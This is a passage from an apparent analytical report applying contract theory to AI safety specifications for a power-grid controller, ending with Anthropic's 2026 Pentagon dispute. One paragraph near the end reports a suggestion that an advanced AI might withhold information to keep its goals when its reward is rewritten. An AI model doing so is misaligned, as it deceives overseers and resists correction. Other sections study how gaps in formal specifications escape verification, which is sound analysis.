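All of this assumes that the parties calculate what they stand to gain. But people also retaliate when it costs them money, like the buyers in the laboratory who refused profitable test offers after a challenge. In 2008, Hart and Moore based a second theory on this tendency.

In this theory, a contract agreed in a competitive market serves as a reference point. Neither side feels entitled to anything outside it, but each feels entitled to the best outcome it allows. A party that gets less than this responds by *shading*, which means doing what the contract literally requires but withholding the goodwill that makes the work useful. Shading reduces the other side's payoff by a fraction θ of the shortfall.

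Hart's numerical example can be applied to a yearly software change worth 20 to the operator. The change costs the developer 10 in an easy winter and 16 in a hard one, and no court can verify which it was. A flexible contract lets the operator choose a price between 10 and 16. In an easy winter the operator pays 10, the developer feels short-changed by 6, and with θ at one half, the developer's shading costs the operator 3. Offering more would not help, because each extra pound reduces shading by only 50p. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10, which prevents resentment, but the developer then makes no change in a hard winter. If one winter in five is hard, the operator's expected gain is 8 under the rigid contract and 6.4 under the flexible one. If half are hard, the flexible contract is better, at 5.5 against 5.

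Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory with students in Zurich over 15 rounds. In each round, a buyer chose between a rigid contract with a fixed price and a flexible one that let the buyer pick a price later, up to 140. Sellers competed for the contract in an auction, which set the rigid contract's price or the flexible contract's minimum price. A random draw then set the seller's cost at 20 (80% probability) or 80 (20%). The rigid contract's price never covered the higher cost, so when the cost was 80, the parties to a rigid contract did not trade and earned 10 each.

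Finally, the seller chose between normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, and low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. The researchers reshuffled the groups every round to limit the effect of reputation. If everyone had cared only about money, the flexible contract would have earned buyers 93 on average and the rigid one 86.

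| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers chose low quality more often under the flexible contract, even though it paid them more. Buyers chose the rigid contract half the time overall, and the share rose from 38% in the first round to 56% in the last. Combined profit was about 96 under both contracts, so with these numbers the rigid contract raised buyers' profit but not the total. The behaviour of 51 of the 68 sellers fitted the theory, but 27 of them never chose low quality, which self-interest would also explain.

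When the researchers lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, buyers could no longer choose the price in high-cost rounds. Sellers then delivered normal quality in 95% of those rounds, up from 70%, although buyers paid slightly less. On a grid, a short list of permitted sequences of cuts might cause less resentment than open discretion while leaving some room to adapt.

In the other variation, a computer drew the prices from earlier auction results, so sellers received similar terms without competing for them. Normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%. *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, reports a fall to 67% in a related experiment where the buyer already knew the price when choosing the contract. Sellers seem to accept a harsh price more readily when a market has set it. Developers may compete for a grid contract, but there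 is usually only one operator and one safety body, so the terms agreed with them will have less of the legitimacy that a market provides.

According to Hart, flexible contracts worked better when buyers could tell sellers beforehand how they would set the price in each situation. In a different experiment by Jordi Brandts and colleagues, letting the parties talk freely made flexible contracts work better than rigid ones.

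A developer that felt cheated after a shortage could answer calls slowly or send its least experienced engineers. Software agents that only maximise profit, like those tested by Yao and colleagues, should not shade their performance in this way when it costs them money, but people will still maintain the controller, and they may do so.

### Loyalty and equity as contract terms

Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose to reduce shading by writing social norms into the contract as guiding principles. The parties promise to apply these principles to cases the contract does not cover, rather than trying to list every case in advance. *Loyalty* means treating the other party's interests as comparable in importance to one's own. *Equity* means seeking a proportionate division of resources, rights and risks. The full method adds honesty, integrity, autonomy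 and reciprocity.

In their model, the principles make each party give more weight to the other's payoff when judging what is reasonable. Suppose an unforeseen event hurts the developer, and a full concession would cost the operator 10 and spare the developer 15. If each party considers only itself, the operator concedes nothing and the developer feels entitled to everything. Together they lose the net gain of 5 and, with θ at one half, another 7.5 through shading. If each party instead gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.4 and moderately dislikes unequal outcomes, the operator concedes 40% and the developer expects 77%. The total loss falls from 12.5 to about 5.8.

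The claim that the principles raise this weight is an assumption of the model, so evidence for it has to come from practice. The most detailed case concerns a health authority on Vancouver Island and the doctors who looked after its hospital patients. Their 2008 contract allowed for changes in workload but did not specify when the authority had to pay for more hours. As family doctors withdrew from hospital work, the hospital doctors repeatedly asked for more hours without success. Some eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the authority suspended some doctors' privileges.

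The two sides began work on a contract with guiding principles in 2016 and signed it in 2018. The contract contained nothing about pandemics. When Covid-19 arrived, patient numbers fell by 60%, but the remaining patients were sicker. The doctors accepted fewer hours, and therefore less pay, and all of them kept their jobs. Both sides say they bring out the principles at the start of each meeting.

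Frydlinger and Hart describe a few other successes, mostly in managing company buildings, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. Another reason for caution is that Frydlinger is a lawyer who helped develop the method. The parties also adopted regular meetings and a shared vision along with the principles, so nobody can tell how much the principles contributed. A party could also misuse a vague principle by threatening to sue over it to extract a concession.

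Loyalty and equity are hard to put into a formal specification. An engineer could build the model's weight into the controller's objective, but the controller would need to know what each pattern of cuts is worth to each party, which again no verifier can observe. A fixed weight would also be another rule written before anyone knew the case. Language models could interpret the principles in words, but He and colleagues found that models often disagreed about rules this broad.

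The principles may also lose some of their force when they are carried over from contracts to formal AI safety specifications. Frydlinger and Hart think the principles work because people already accept the norms behind them, and that a promise to follow an arbitrary bargaining procedure would have less force. This explanation applies to engineers and officials, but not to a proof. As a longer-term approach, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI systems that can replicate how people use shared norms to fill the gaps in a contract.

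For now, the parties could apply the principles only to decisions that people make, such as the settlement after a shortage, and formalise the procedure around those decisions. The agreement can state exactly who must meet, within how many days, and which logs they must bring.

### How well the condition fits AI

Abuse of an AI controller can be hard to see, because a small change to a price signal may look like an ordinary forecast error. If the other party notices a breach only with probability q, the condition becomes

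g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ).

With a gain of 3, a value of 1 and a one-in-four chance of discovery, δ must be at least 0.92 instead of 0.75. Shared logs that raised the chance to three in four would lower the requirement to 0.8. Such logs need to convince only the other party, not a court. Monitoring can therefore repair much of this weakness, unless false alarms lead the parties to stop cooperating.

Shorter review periods help when the gain from abuse builds up over time. Suppose a developer could make £12 million a year by quietly favouring its own customers, cooperation is worth £4 million a year, and the developer values next year's payoffs at 0.7 times this year's. With annual checks, it would need a weight of at least 0.75 to keep its promise, so it will cheat. With quarterly checks, the gain before discovery is £3 million and cooperation is worth £1 million a quarter, so the required weight is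 still 0.75. But the developer's weight on the next quarter is about 0.91, so it keeps its promise.

Neither remedy does much about rare cases with very large stakes. A party may take the whole gain in one night, before any review, and may not care who finds out. Promises are also harder to sustain when cases are rare. Suppose the yearly weight is 0.95 and cooperation is worth v per case. If a case arises every year, a party has reason to keep its promise as long as breaking it would gain at most 19 times v. If a case arises once a decade, the weight on the next one is only about 0.6, and the limit falls to 1.5 times v. The parties could increase their dealings on ordinary matters, so that a breach would put more at risk. They would still do better to write firm rules for the rare cases with very large stakes and rely on trust for the small ones.

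Rapid progress in AI weakens the condition in two ways. A developer that expects a rival to replace it soon has little future business to lose, and an operator that can soon buy a better controller elsewhere has a better fallback. Frequent reviews can keep the terms up to date, but they cannot make either side expect a longer relationship. The parties may also resist changing the terms. Hart describes work with Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka in which each contract becomes the reference point for the next. This makes renewal easy while conditions stay the same, but after a large change, old ideas of fairness can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

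Turnover has a similar effect, since an official who will leave after the next election may care little about the safety body's reputation in ten years. Successors may not know what their predecessors promised, or may not feel bound by it. Frydlinger and Hart call this problem "the new sheriff in town" and cite it as a reason to put the principles in the formal contract. A written record and a joint review whenever a senior person leaves would preserve the understanding, but they would not give the departing official a reason to keep to it.

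The small number of parties has mixed effects. Three organisations can agree more easily than thirty on what counts as abuse, and if they have few alternatives, each has a lot to lose from a breakdown. But the condition assumes that the injured party will stop cooperating. An operator whose grid depends on one developer may have to forgive almost anything, and a developer that knows this has little to fear from abusing its discretion.

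Repeated dealings can also sustain an informal agreement that harms the public. The operator and the developer might agree to keep power cuts away from data centres and share what the data centres pay for the favour. An official who hopes to work for the developer might not object. The households that lose power are not part of the relationship, so they cannot respond by withdrawing cooperation. If the safety body published every use of discretion, with the districts affected, those households might notice the pattern.

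## Leaving cases out on purpose

Some gaps in an agreement surprise only one party, because the other foresaw the case and kept quiet. *Strategic incompleteness* means that a party leaves a foreseeable case out of an agreement to benefit itself. Whether the omission helps that party depends on who holds the residual control right and what the other party knows. The theory again concerns buyers and sellers, so applying it to the grid is an inference, and the grid numbers are invented.

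### What silence is worth

Suppose the developer has the right to decide uncovered cases and knows there is a 20% chance that data centres will cause a shortage. If the parties write a rule for that case, each gets £5 million if there is a shortage. If they leave it out, the developer decides and gets £8 million, and the operator gets £2 million. Leaving the case out therefore earns the developer an extra 0.2 × (8 − 5) = £0.6 million on average, and costs the operator the same amount.

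An operator that sees this will demand 0.6 before it signs, so the developer gains nothing overall by omitting the case. The parties may still omit it to save drafting costs, which harms neither of them. If the omission also wastes value, so that the operator gets 1 instead of 2, the operator will demand 0.8. That is more than the developer gains from the omission, so the developer itself will want the rule in the contract, as long as drafting it costs less than 0.2.

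A party gains by staying silent about a case if the other side does not foresee it. It can also gain if the other side foresees the case but cannot accept compensation. A safety body could not take £600,000 for agreeing to a gap, but it might sign anyway if it valued the rest of the agreement more than closing the gap. Silence also benefits a party if the people who lose are not part of the negotiation. When households bear the loss, the operator has no reason to demand anything and may even share the gain.

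Often the operator only suspects that the developer is hiding such a case. If it puts the chance at one in four, it will demand 0.15. A developer that is hiding a case still gains 0.45, but a developer with nothing to hide loses 0.15, so it would like to prove that its specification has no such gap.

### The cost of looking for trouble

Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008) models parties who know that a contract may be flawed but not how. A buyer and a seller can sign a contract for a standard design, but either can first spend time and money thinking about how the design might fail. If it does fail, the seller can correct it after delivery and charge for the correction.

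Suppose a controller is worth 20 to the operator and costs the developer 10. There is a 20% chance that the standard design lacks a feature worth 6, which the developer could add later at no cost. With equal bargaining power, the developer would charge 3 for the feature. If neither side has looked for flaws, they agree on 14.4, compared with 15 for a design they know to be right. Tirole calls the difference of 0.6 the hold-up discount, and it equals the sum the operator demanded in the earlier example.

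Suppose the developer discovers the flaw before signing. If it tells the operator, the two contract for the right design and the developer earns 5. If it keeps quiet, it earns 4.4 from the sale and 3 from the later correction, or 7.4 in total. It cannot sell the information either, because describing the right design reveals everything the operator needs to know.

The operator has the opposite incentive. If the developer does not expect a search, being certain to find any flaw would raise the operator's expected payoff by 0.48, so the operator would pay lawyers and engineers up to that amount. But correcting the flaw is free whenever it happens, so the search only moves money from the developer to the operator, and the fees are wasted. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete. He also notes that a buyer does best to be clever without seeming so. A developer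 that expects a thorough search will offer no discount, so the operator may not keep the 0.48.

A search creates value when late corrections are expensive. If adding the feature after delivery cost 5, a developer that kept quiet would earn 4.4 from the sale and 0.5 from the correction, so it would do slightly better to reveal the flaw. In this example, the developer keeps quiet about flaws that cost less than 4.8 to correct later and reveals the rest. That is reassuring only if the developer and the operator bear the cost of a late correction. Much of the cost of correcting a grid controller during a shortage would fall on households, so the developer might keep quiet about an expensive flaw too.

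Tirole also predicts that parties in a long relationship will write less complete contracts, because they expect to treat each other well and so have less reason to look for what could go wrong. The usual explanation is that trust makes up for gaps that were there anyway, but in this model the relationship also causes gaps.

### When proposing a clause is bad news

A party may also avoid a subject because raising it would reveal something. An athlete who asks for extra health insurance, for example, may make the club suspect an injury. In *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, Spier (1992) proved that when clauses are costly to draft or enforce, private information makes contracts more incomplete than they would be if both sides knew the same things.

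Suppose a surge in demand would cost the operator 10. Half the developers sell controllers with a 10% risk of a surge, half sell controllers with a 30% risk, and only the developer knows which kind it sells. The operator takes 2 off the price to cover the average risk. A clause about surges would reduce the operator's loss from 10 to 7 but would cost the developer 0.8 to draft and enforce.

If everyone knew the risks, a developer with a riskier controller would include the clause. The operator would deduct 2.1 instead of 3, saving the developer 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 the clause costs. When the risks are private, the operator would infer from the proposal that the controller is the riskier kind. The developer would then lose 2.9, compared with 2 if it kept quiet, so it does not mention surges. A developer with a safer controller does not mention them either, because the clause would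 reduce the expected damage by only 0.3.

If drafting the clause cost nothing, every developer could include it, and including it would reveal nothing. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, treat this dependence on costs as a weakness of the explanation. Private information usually distorts a contract term without removing it. In a standard insurance model, for example, low-risk customers get less cover than they want but still get some. Private information also explains little about events on which neither side is better informed. Few contracts in 2020 had a clause about pandemics, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart knew of no rush to add such clauses afterwards.

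As AI makes drafting cheaper, fewer gaps in AI specifications should come from fear of sending a bad signal. But producing evidence that a clause applies may remain expensive, and Spier's result holds for that cost too.

### Silence that serves both sides

Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that vagueness is often "an essential feature of a well-designed contract". If a court cannot verify some part of a party's performance, it is often best to leave another part open even though a court could verify it. A contract might fix the price of a good but not the quantity. The buyer can then order more when the quality is high, which rewards the seller for quality that no court could verify.

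On the grid, suppose the developer charges 1 for each district the controller manages and spends 0.6 on running it there. Careful maintenance costs another 5, and the operator can see whether the developer does it but can't prove it. If the contract fixes the number of districts at 40, the developer saves 5 by being careless. Suppose instead that the operator may choose the number, and would choose 40 districts with careful maintenance and 20 without. The developer then earns 11 if it is careful and 8 if it is not, so it is careful.

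This works because the open decision belongs to the party that careless work would hurt. If the developer could choose the number of districts, it would connect all 40 and skip the maintenance. A safety body could do the same by leaving the controller's permitted area unspecified and extending it as the developer proved careful.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart give a different reason for leaving a clause out, based on the theory of contracts as reference points. Suppose the operator sometimes needs emergency work from the developer, and the parties consider a clause that sets the price at 13 whenever data centres cause a shortage. In a mild shortage, the work is worth 10 to the operator and costs the developer 6. In a severe one, it is worth 20 and costs 16. A court can establish that data centres caused the shortage, but not how severe it was. Now suppose a storm brings down power lines, which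 the contract does not mention, and the work is worth 50 and costs 30.

Without the clause, parties who both consider an equal split fair agree on a price of 40 after the storm. With it, each party bases its claim on the case that favours it. The developer points to the mild shortage, in which it would have earned 7, adds half of the extra gain and feels entitled to 45. The operator points to the severe shortage, in which the developer would have lost 3, and by the same reasoning expects to pay 35. They settle on 40, and each resents being 5 worse off than it expected. If each pound of resentment leads a party to withhold 50p worth of goodwill, the clause costs them 5 in total. In this example, changing the price in the clause would not reduce that loss.

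The clause would be worth having if the parties disagreed strongly about fairness. If each felt entitled to nearly the whole gain, they would quarrel over the storm with or without the clause, but the clause would settle the shortages that data centres cause. A clause that covers one precisely defined situation also helps if the gains at stake in other situations are at least half as large as the gains it covers. A formal language can define a shortage to the nearest megawatt, so fear of later quarrels should be a weaker reason to leave cases out of an AI specification than out of an ordinary contract. But the parties could still argue about what the emergency work costs the developer, which a precise measurement of the shortage does not reveal.

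When at least one party knew about an omitted case, a rough test for harmful silence is whether the parties would still leave it out if everyone affected knew.

| Why the case is missing | Would fully informed parties still omit it? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The party with the right to decide hid it | No, unless drafting costs too much | The other party, or people outside the talks |
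| Raising it would have revealed bad news | Not if the clause is worth its cost | Developers with safer controllers, who accept a lower price |
| An open term rewards good work | Yes | Nobody at the table |
| A clause would cause later quarrels | Yes | Nobody at the table |

The households belong in this test too. They might object to an omission that suits both the operator and the developer.

### Giving the gap to the party that knows less

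Courts have traditionally tried to fill a gap in a contract with the term that informed parties would have chosen. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a lawmaker should sometimes choose a rule that the informed party dislikes, so that this party has to speak up to avoid it. They called this a *penalty default*.

The standard example is the 1854 English case Hadley v. Baxendale. A miller hired a carrier to transport a steam engine's broken crankshaft so that it could be copied. The carrier was several days late, the mill stood idle, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits. A miller who could suffer unusually large losses therefore has to say so in advance and pay for extra protection, so the carrier knows to take extra care.

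The agreement for the grid could give the operator the right to decide any case that the developer did not disclose. In the first example, the developer would then get 2 in the hidden case and the operator 8, while writing the case down would still give each of them 5. The developer, which previously gained 0.6 by staying silent, would now lose 0.6, so it would do better to disclose the case as long as its share of the drafting cost is below 0.6.

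Whether the developer gains by disclosing a case depends on when it does so. While the whole agreement is still open, the parties can divide the newly disclosed case equally along with everything else. If they have already settled the rest, the operator can say it is happy with the current draft and demand 0.6 for adding the clause, which leaves the developer with no gain from disclosing. The agreement could prevent this by sending every disclosed case to a neutral arbitrator if the parties cannot agree on a rule for it.

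### Why the informed party may still keep quiet

Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objects that disclosing one risk can reveal others. A miller who asks for protection against a large loss may also be more likely to suffer ordinary losses, and a carrier who realises this will charge more for those too. The miller may therefore prefer limited protection at the average customer's price. Adler adds that someone likely to injure others will not freely admit it.

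Suppose the operator would take the data-centre problem as a sign of other faults and cut the price by 1.2. The developer would keep quiet about the problem even if the penalty default left it with nothing in the uncovered case, because a 20% chance of losing 5 is an expected loss of only 1. The operator would hold a right it might not be able to use well and still not know about the problem.

*Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules*, by Johnston, starts from the way people haggle. A customer who wants a low price acts as if the service is worth little to them, but the penalty default requires them to admit that it is worth a great deal. The carrier wants the customer to believe that delays are rare, so it will not volunteer the information that would make protection attractive. In an informal survey of hundreds of cases over about 120 years, Johnston found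 few in which customers even claimed to have warned of unusually large losses. Johnston does not consider this conclusive. Court cases also give a poor picture of agreements that worked, since a customer who gave a warning and bought protection may never have needed to sue.

### Trivial clauses, inexpert decisions and secrets

A penalty default can also produce too much disclosure. Suppose a case has a one in 10,000 chance of happening and would cost the developer £3 million if undisclosed. Disclosing it is then worth £300 to the developer, and an AI system might draft the clause for £1. If each clause takes the safety body £2,000 of staff time to review, 10,000 such clauses would cost it £20 million and save the developer an expected £3 million. The developer might also hope that nobody notices the one important clause among them.

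Charging the developer a fee equal to the cost of review would prevent most of the excess disclosures. If the fee were £2,000 a clause, the developer would disclose a case with these stakes only if its probability were above one in 1,500. The agreement could also require the developer to rank its disclosures by expected harm, and treat a serious case ranked near the bottom as undisclosed.

A harder problem is that the less informed party may decide badly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a penalty default gives formal authority to the party least likely to have real authority. It also cannot prompt anyone to disclose a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose that disclosing a foreseen case adds 4 to its total value, because engineers can prepare for it, and that an inexpert decision in an unforeseen case loses 4. Even if the developer discloses every case it foresaw, the rule is worthwhile only if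 those are more than half of all cases.

The parties could let whoever is most competent decide the case, and separately fine a developer that had foreseen and hidden it. If the developer keeps the right to decide, the fine must exceed the 3 it gains in the hidden case, or 6 if auditors discover only half of all hidden cases. Adler warns that when damages are fixed, the party who would receive the money may invent a breach. An operator that received the fine would likewise have a reason to find uncovered cases everywhere, so the money should go to someone else. Proving that the developer foresaw the case may also be difficult.

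Disclosure can itself do harm. A precise description of the price signal that makes dozens of data centres overload a grid would help anyone who wanted to cause a blackout. Forced disclosure can also weaken the incentive to look for problems. Johnston points out that economists who study law usually accept that people should be allowed to keep some kinds of information private, partly because they would otherwise earn nothing from finding it. A developer that had to disclose every discovery might stop searching, and could then truthfully say it had foreseen no problems.

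Confidential disclosure to the safety body would remove much of the danger. Ammann also hopes for certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information, perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement true without revealing why. On a grid, such a certificate could show that the controller meets the specification in a secret world model. It would show that the model includes the data centres' reaction only if the parties had made that a separate requirement and the certificate covered it.

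### Gaps that a valid proof can hide

A gap left on purpose can be harder to notice in a formal specification than in an ordinary contract, where a reader can at least see that there is no clause about data centres.

One way to leave cases out is to narrow the scope of the world model. A developer that suspects data centres will react to prices can leave that reaction out of M, the set of models the verifier checks. The proof is still valid, and the cap on lost hours still appears to apply to every shortage.

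The definition of a term can also leave cases out. Suppose an engineer defines a customer as "without power" only after 30 minutes of continuous interruption. A controller could then cut a district off for 25 minutes in every hour for ten hours. The residents would lose more than four hours of power, but Lᵢ, the formula's count of lost hours, would be zero. Someone who read only the formula, and not the definition, would miss the problem.

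A rule can also hold because it never applies. Suppose the specification requires the controller to keep hospitals connected whenever data-centre demand exceeds a certain level, but demand never gets that high in any model in M. The verifier will correctly report that the rule holds, and it would report the same for a rule that required the controller to disconnect hospitals under the same condition.

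None of these gaps requires a false statement, and engineers leave all three kinds by accident. A proof may make them harder to find if people take it as a reason to stop reading. Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit these with particular care. The programme is funding tools meant to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It runs until the end of 2027, and how many gaps such tools will find is not yet known.

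AI systems look well suited to parts of the search because a computer can experiment on a formal specification. Before the parties sign, a tool could change the 30-minute threshold to 20 and check whether the proof still works. It could remove each assumption in turn to find which guarantees depend on it, and list the rules that apply in no model. It could also suggest reactions missing from M, though nothing would guarantee a complete list.

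Who runs the tool also matters. Tirole finds that parties tend to look for news that is bad for themselves, so the developer's tool and the operator's tool might both ignore risks that fall on households. If each side also pays for its own search to gain an advantage in bargaining, much of the money is wasted. The parties would avoid both problems by paying jointly for a single search and sharing the results with each other and with someone who represents the households. The record of that search would also show which cases the developer knew about, which is the evidence needed to fine it for concealment.

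### Evidence about motives in AI rules

There is little good public evidence that anyone has left an AI rule vague in order to profit from the gap. Some clearly deliberate omissions are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a technique in which engineers hide from a learning system where its training data came from, because the system then performs better on new data. The engineers state their purpose openly, and the omission is meant to help the user.

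In other cases, we don't know why a documented gap exists. When Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's specification, they found no rule to distinguish a bare refusal from one that offered safer alternatives. OpenAI may have wanted to leave that choice open, or nobody may have thought of it. Ammann's public reasons for changing ARIA's programme do not explain why ARIA dropped the phrase "go/no-go decisions", though a suspicious reader might conclude that it wanted to avoid giving stakeholders a firm say.

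Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment come closer to documented intent, since the company chose what to remove and gave a reason. However, it removed evidence from a report rather than leaving a case out of a rule. The redactions show that a developer will sometimes withhold information outsiders want, but not that it writes vague rules for the same purpose.

The lack of evidence only weakly supports the developers' good faith, because a party that hides a case to gain from it has good reason to leave no record. Drafts or minutes would be stronger evidence if they showed that the parties had discussed a case and that the party with the right to decide had then removed the clause covering it. It would also be informative if one developer's specifications repeatedly omitted the cases in which its discretion was most valuable.

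AI systems may eventually have motives of their own for keeping quiet. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that a more advanced system that expects people to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to influence the new version and preserve its original goals. If such a system helped draft a grid specification, its silence could leave a gap that none of the human parties intended.

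Formal specifications could make motives easier to trace. Ammann wants the database that holds models and specifications to preserve abandoned branches along with the final version. If the developer's engineers had added the data centres' reaction to the world model and then removed it, the safety body could find the abandoned branch and ask why they removed it.

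## Who decides uncovered cases in current AI agreements

AI companies write their current agreements in ordinary language, and no verifier checks them. The cases here show who decides in practice when an agreement has a gap, but not how well a formal specification would work. They are also an unusual sample, because the public mostly hears about gaps that the parties failed to settle in private.

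### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic built dedicated models for them, called Claude Gov, and went through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 military customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

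Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it had formal authority over the two uses but very little real authority.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Both sides' terms allowed any use that was not prohibited, but they differed on who would decide new cases. Under its wording, the Pentagon could adopt any new use of AI that Congress had not yet restricted. Anthropic objected that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

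The parties had foreseen both banned uses and written the bans into the contract, but they left a gap about exceptions. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, declared that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Michael's memorandum described this as an approval role in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. If Michael's account is right, the proposed procedure had the same weakness as bargaining during a grid shortage, because there may be no time to call during an operation.

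The contract also seems to have left open how Anthropic could check whether customers obeyed the bans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A company that cannot monitor compliance itself has to ask about it, and the other party may take the question as a threat.

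### A threat that did not produce a deal

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

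On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Under the two-party bargaining formula, the threat should have produced a deal that favoured the Pentagon. Suppose a contract is worth $300 million to the two sides together. Without a deal, the Pentagon gets $100 million from another supplier and the company gets $50 million from other customers. The company's share of a deal is then ½(300 + 50 − 100) = $125 million. If a designation would turn the company's $50 million into a loss of $1 billion, its share becomes ½(300 − 1,000 − 100) = −$400 million.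 The company should accept a deal that loses it $400 million, because refusing would lose it $1 billion.

These figures are invented, but the real stakes were similarly lopsided. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to Clearinghouse's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's court filings presented evidence that the designation could cost the company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

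The formula may have failed because Anthropic cared about more than money. Amodei said the company could not in good conscience agree, and it might also have lost staff or customers by conceding. Or Anthropic may have expected the courts to strike down the designation, in which case the threat was weaker than it looked.

The angry public statements fit Hart and Moore's theory of contracts as reference points better than Grossman and Hart's model of efficient renegotiation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and gave up a model that he had credited with "exquisite capabilities" three days earlier. It is harder to judge whether the breakdown was inefficient overall, because that depends on how much the two uses would have harmed outsiders and how much the restrictions would have hindered the armed forces.

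The case also shows a limit of the theory, which assumes that the same neutral law binds both parties to a contract. The Pentagon was a customer that could also use public powers against its supplier. Anthropic's lawyer said that a government dissatisfied with a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Control over the next version

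Two courts reached different results on the designations, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper hearing. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that law's definition. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

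Lin also examined evidence showing that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim of a back door and argued that it could not trust the company.

The ruling did not end the exclusion. A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit could review the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, that court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

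On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that any person, whatever their motives, might manipulate a product in a way that denies its function. The majority said it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's motives were good. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

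Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because AI would be totally different by then. Lin had looked mainly at who controls the model in use, while the D.C. Circuit majority looked at who controls its successor. These findings are compatible, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

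The majority's reasoning resembles Grossman and Hart's account of ownership, with the model weights as the asset. The Pentagon could not make a good version of the model itself, even though it could reject a bad one. A customer with a copy of the current model is better off if negotiations fail, but only while that model remains useful, so a copy gives less protection when progress is fast. A grid operator with a copy of last year's controller would have the same problem if its data centres had since changed their software.

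But every developer trains its own next version, so the disputed contract term, rather than this kind of influence, set Anthropic apart from other suppliers. The majority itself held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. The majority also took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation (opinion quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

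Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law's references to sabotage and malicious functions limited it to deliberately subversive acts, and that it did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Commentators are similarly divided. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued after the California decision that a supplier of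 critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

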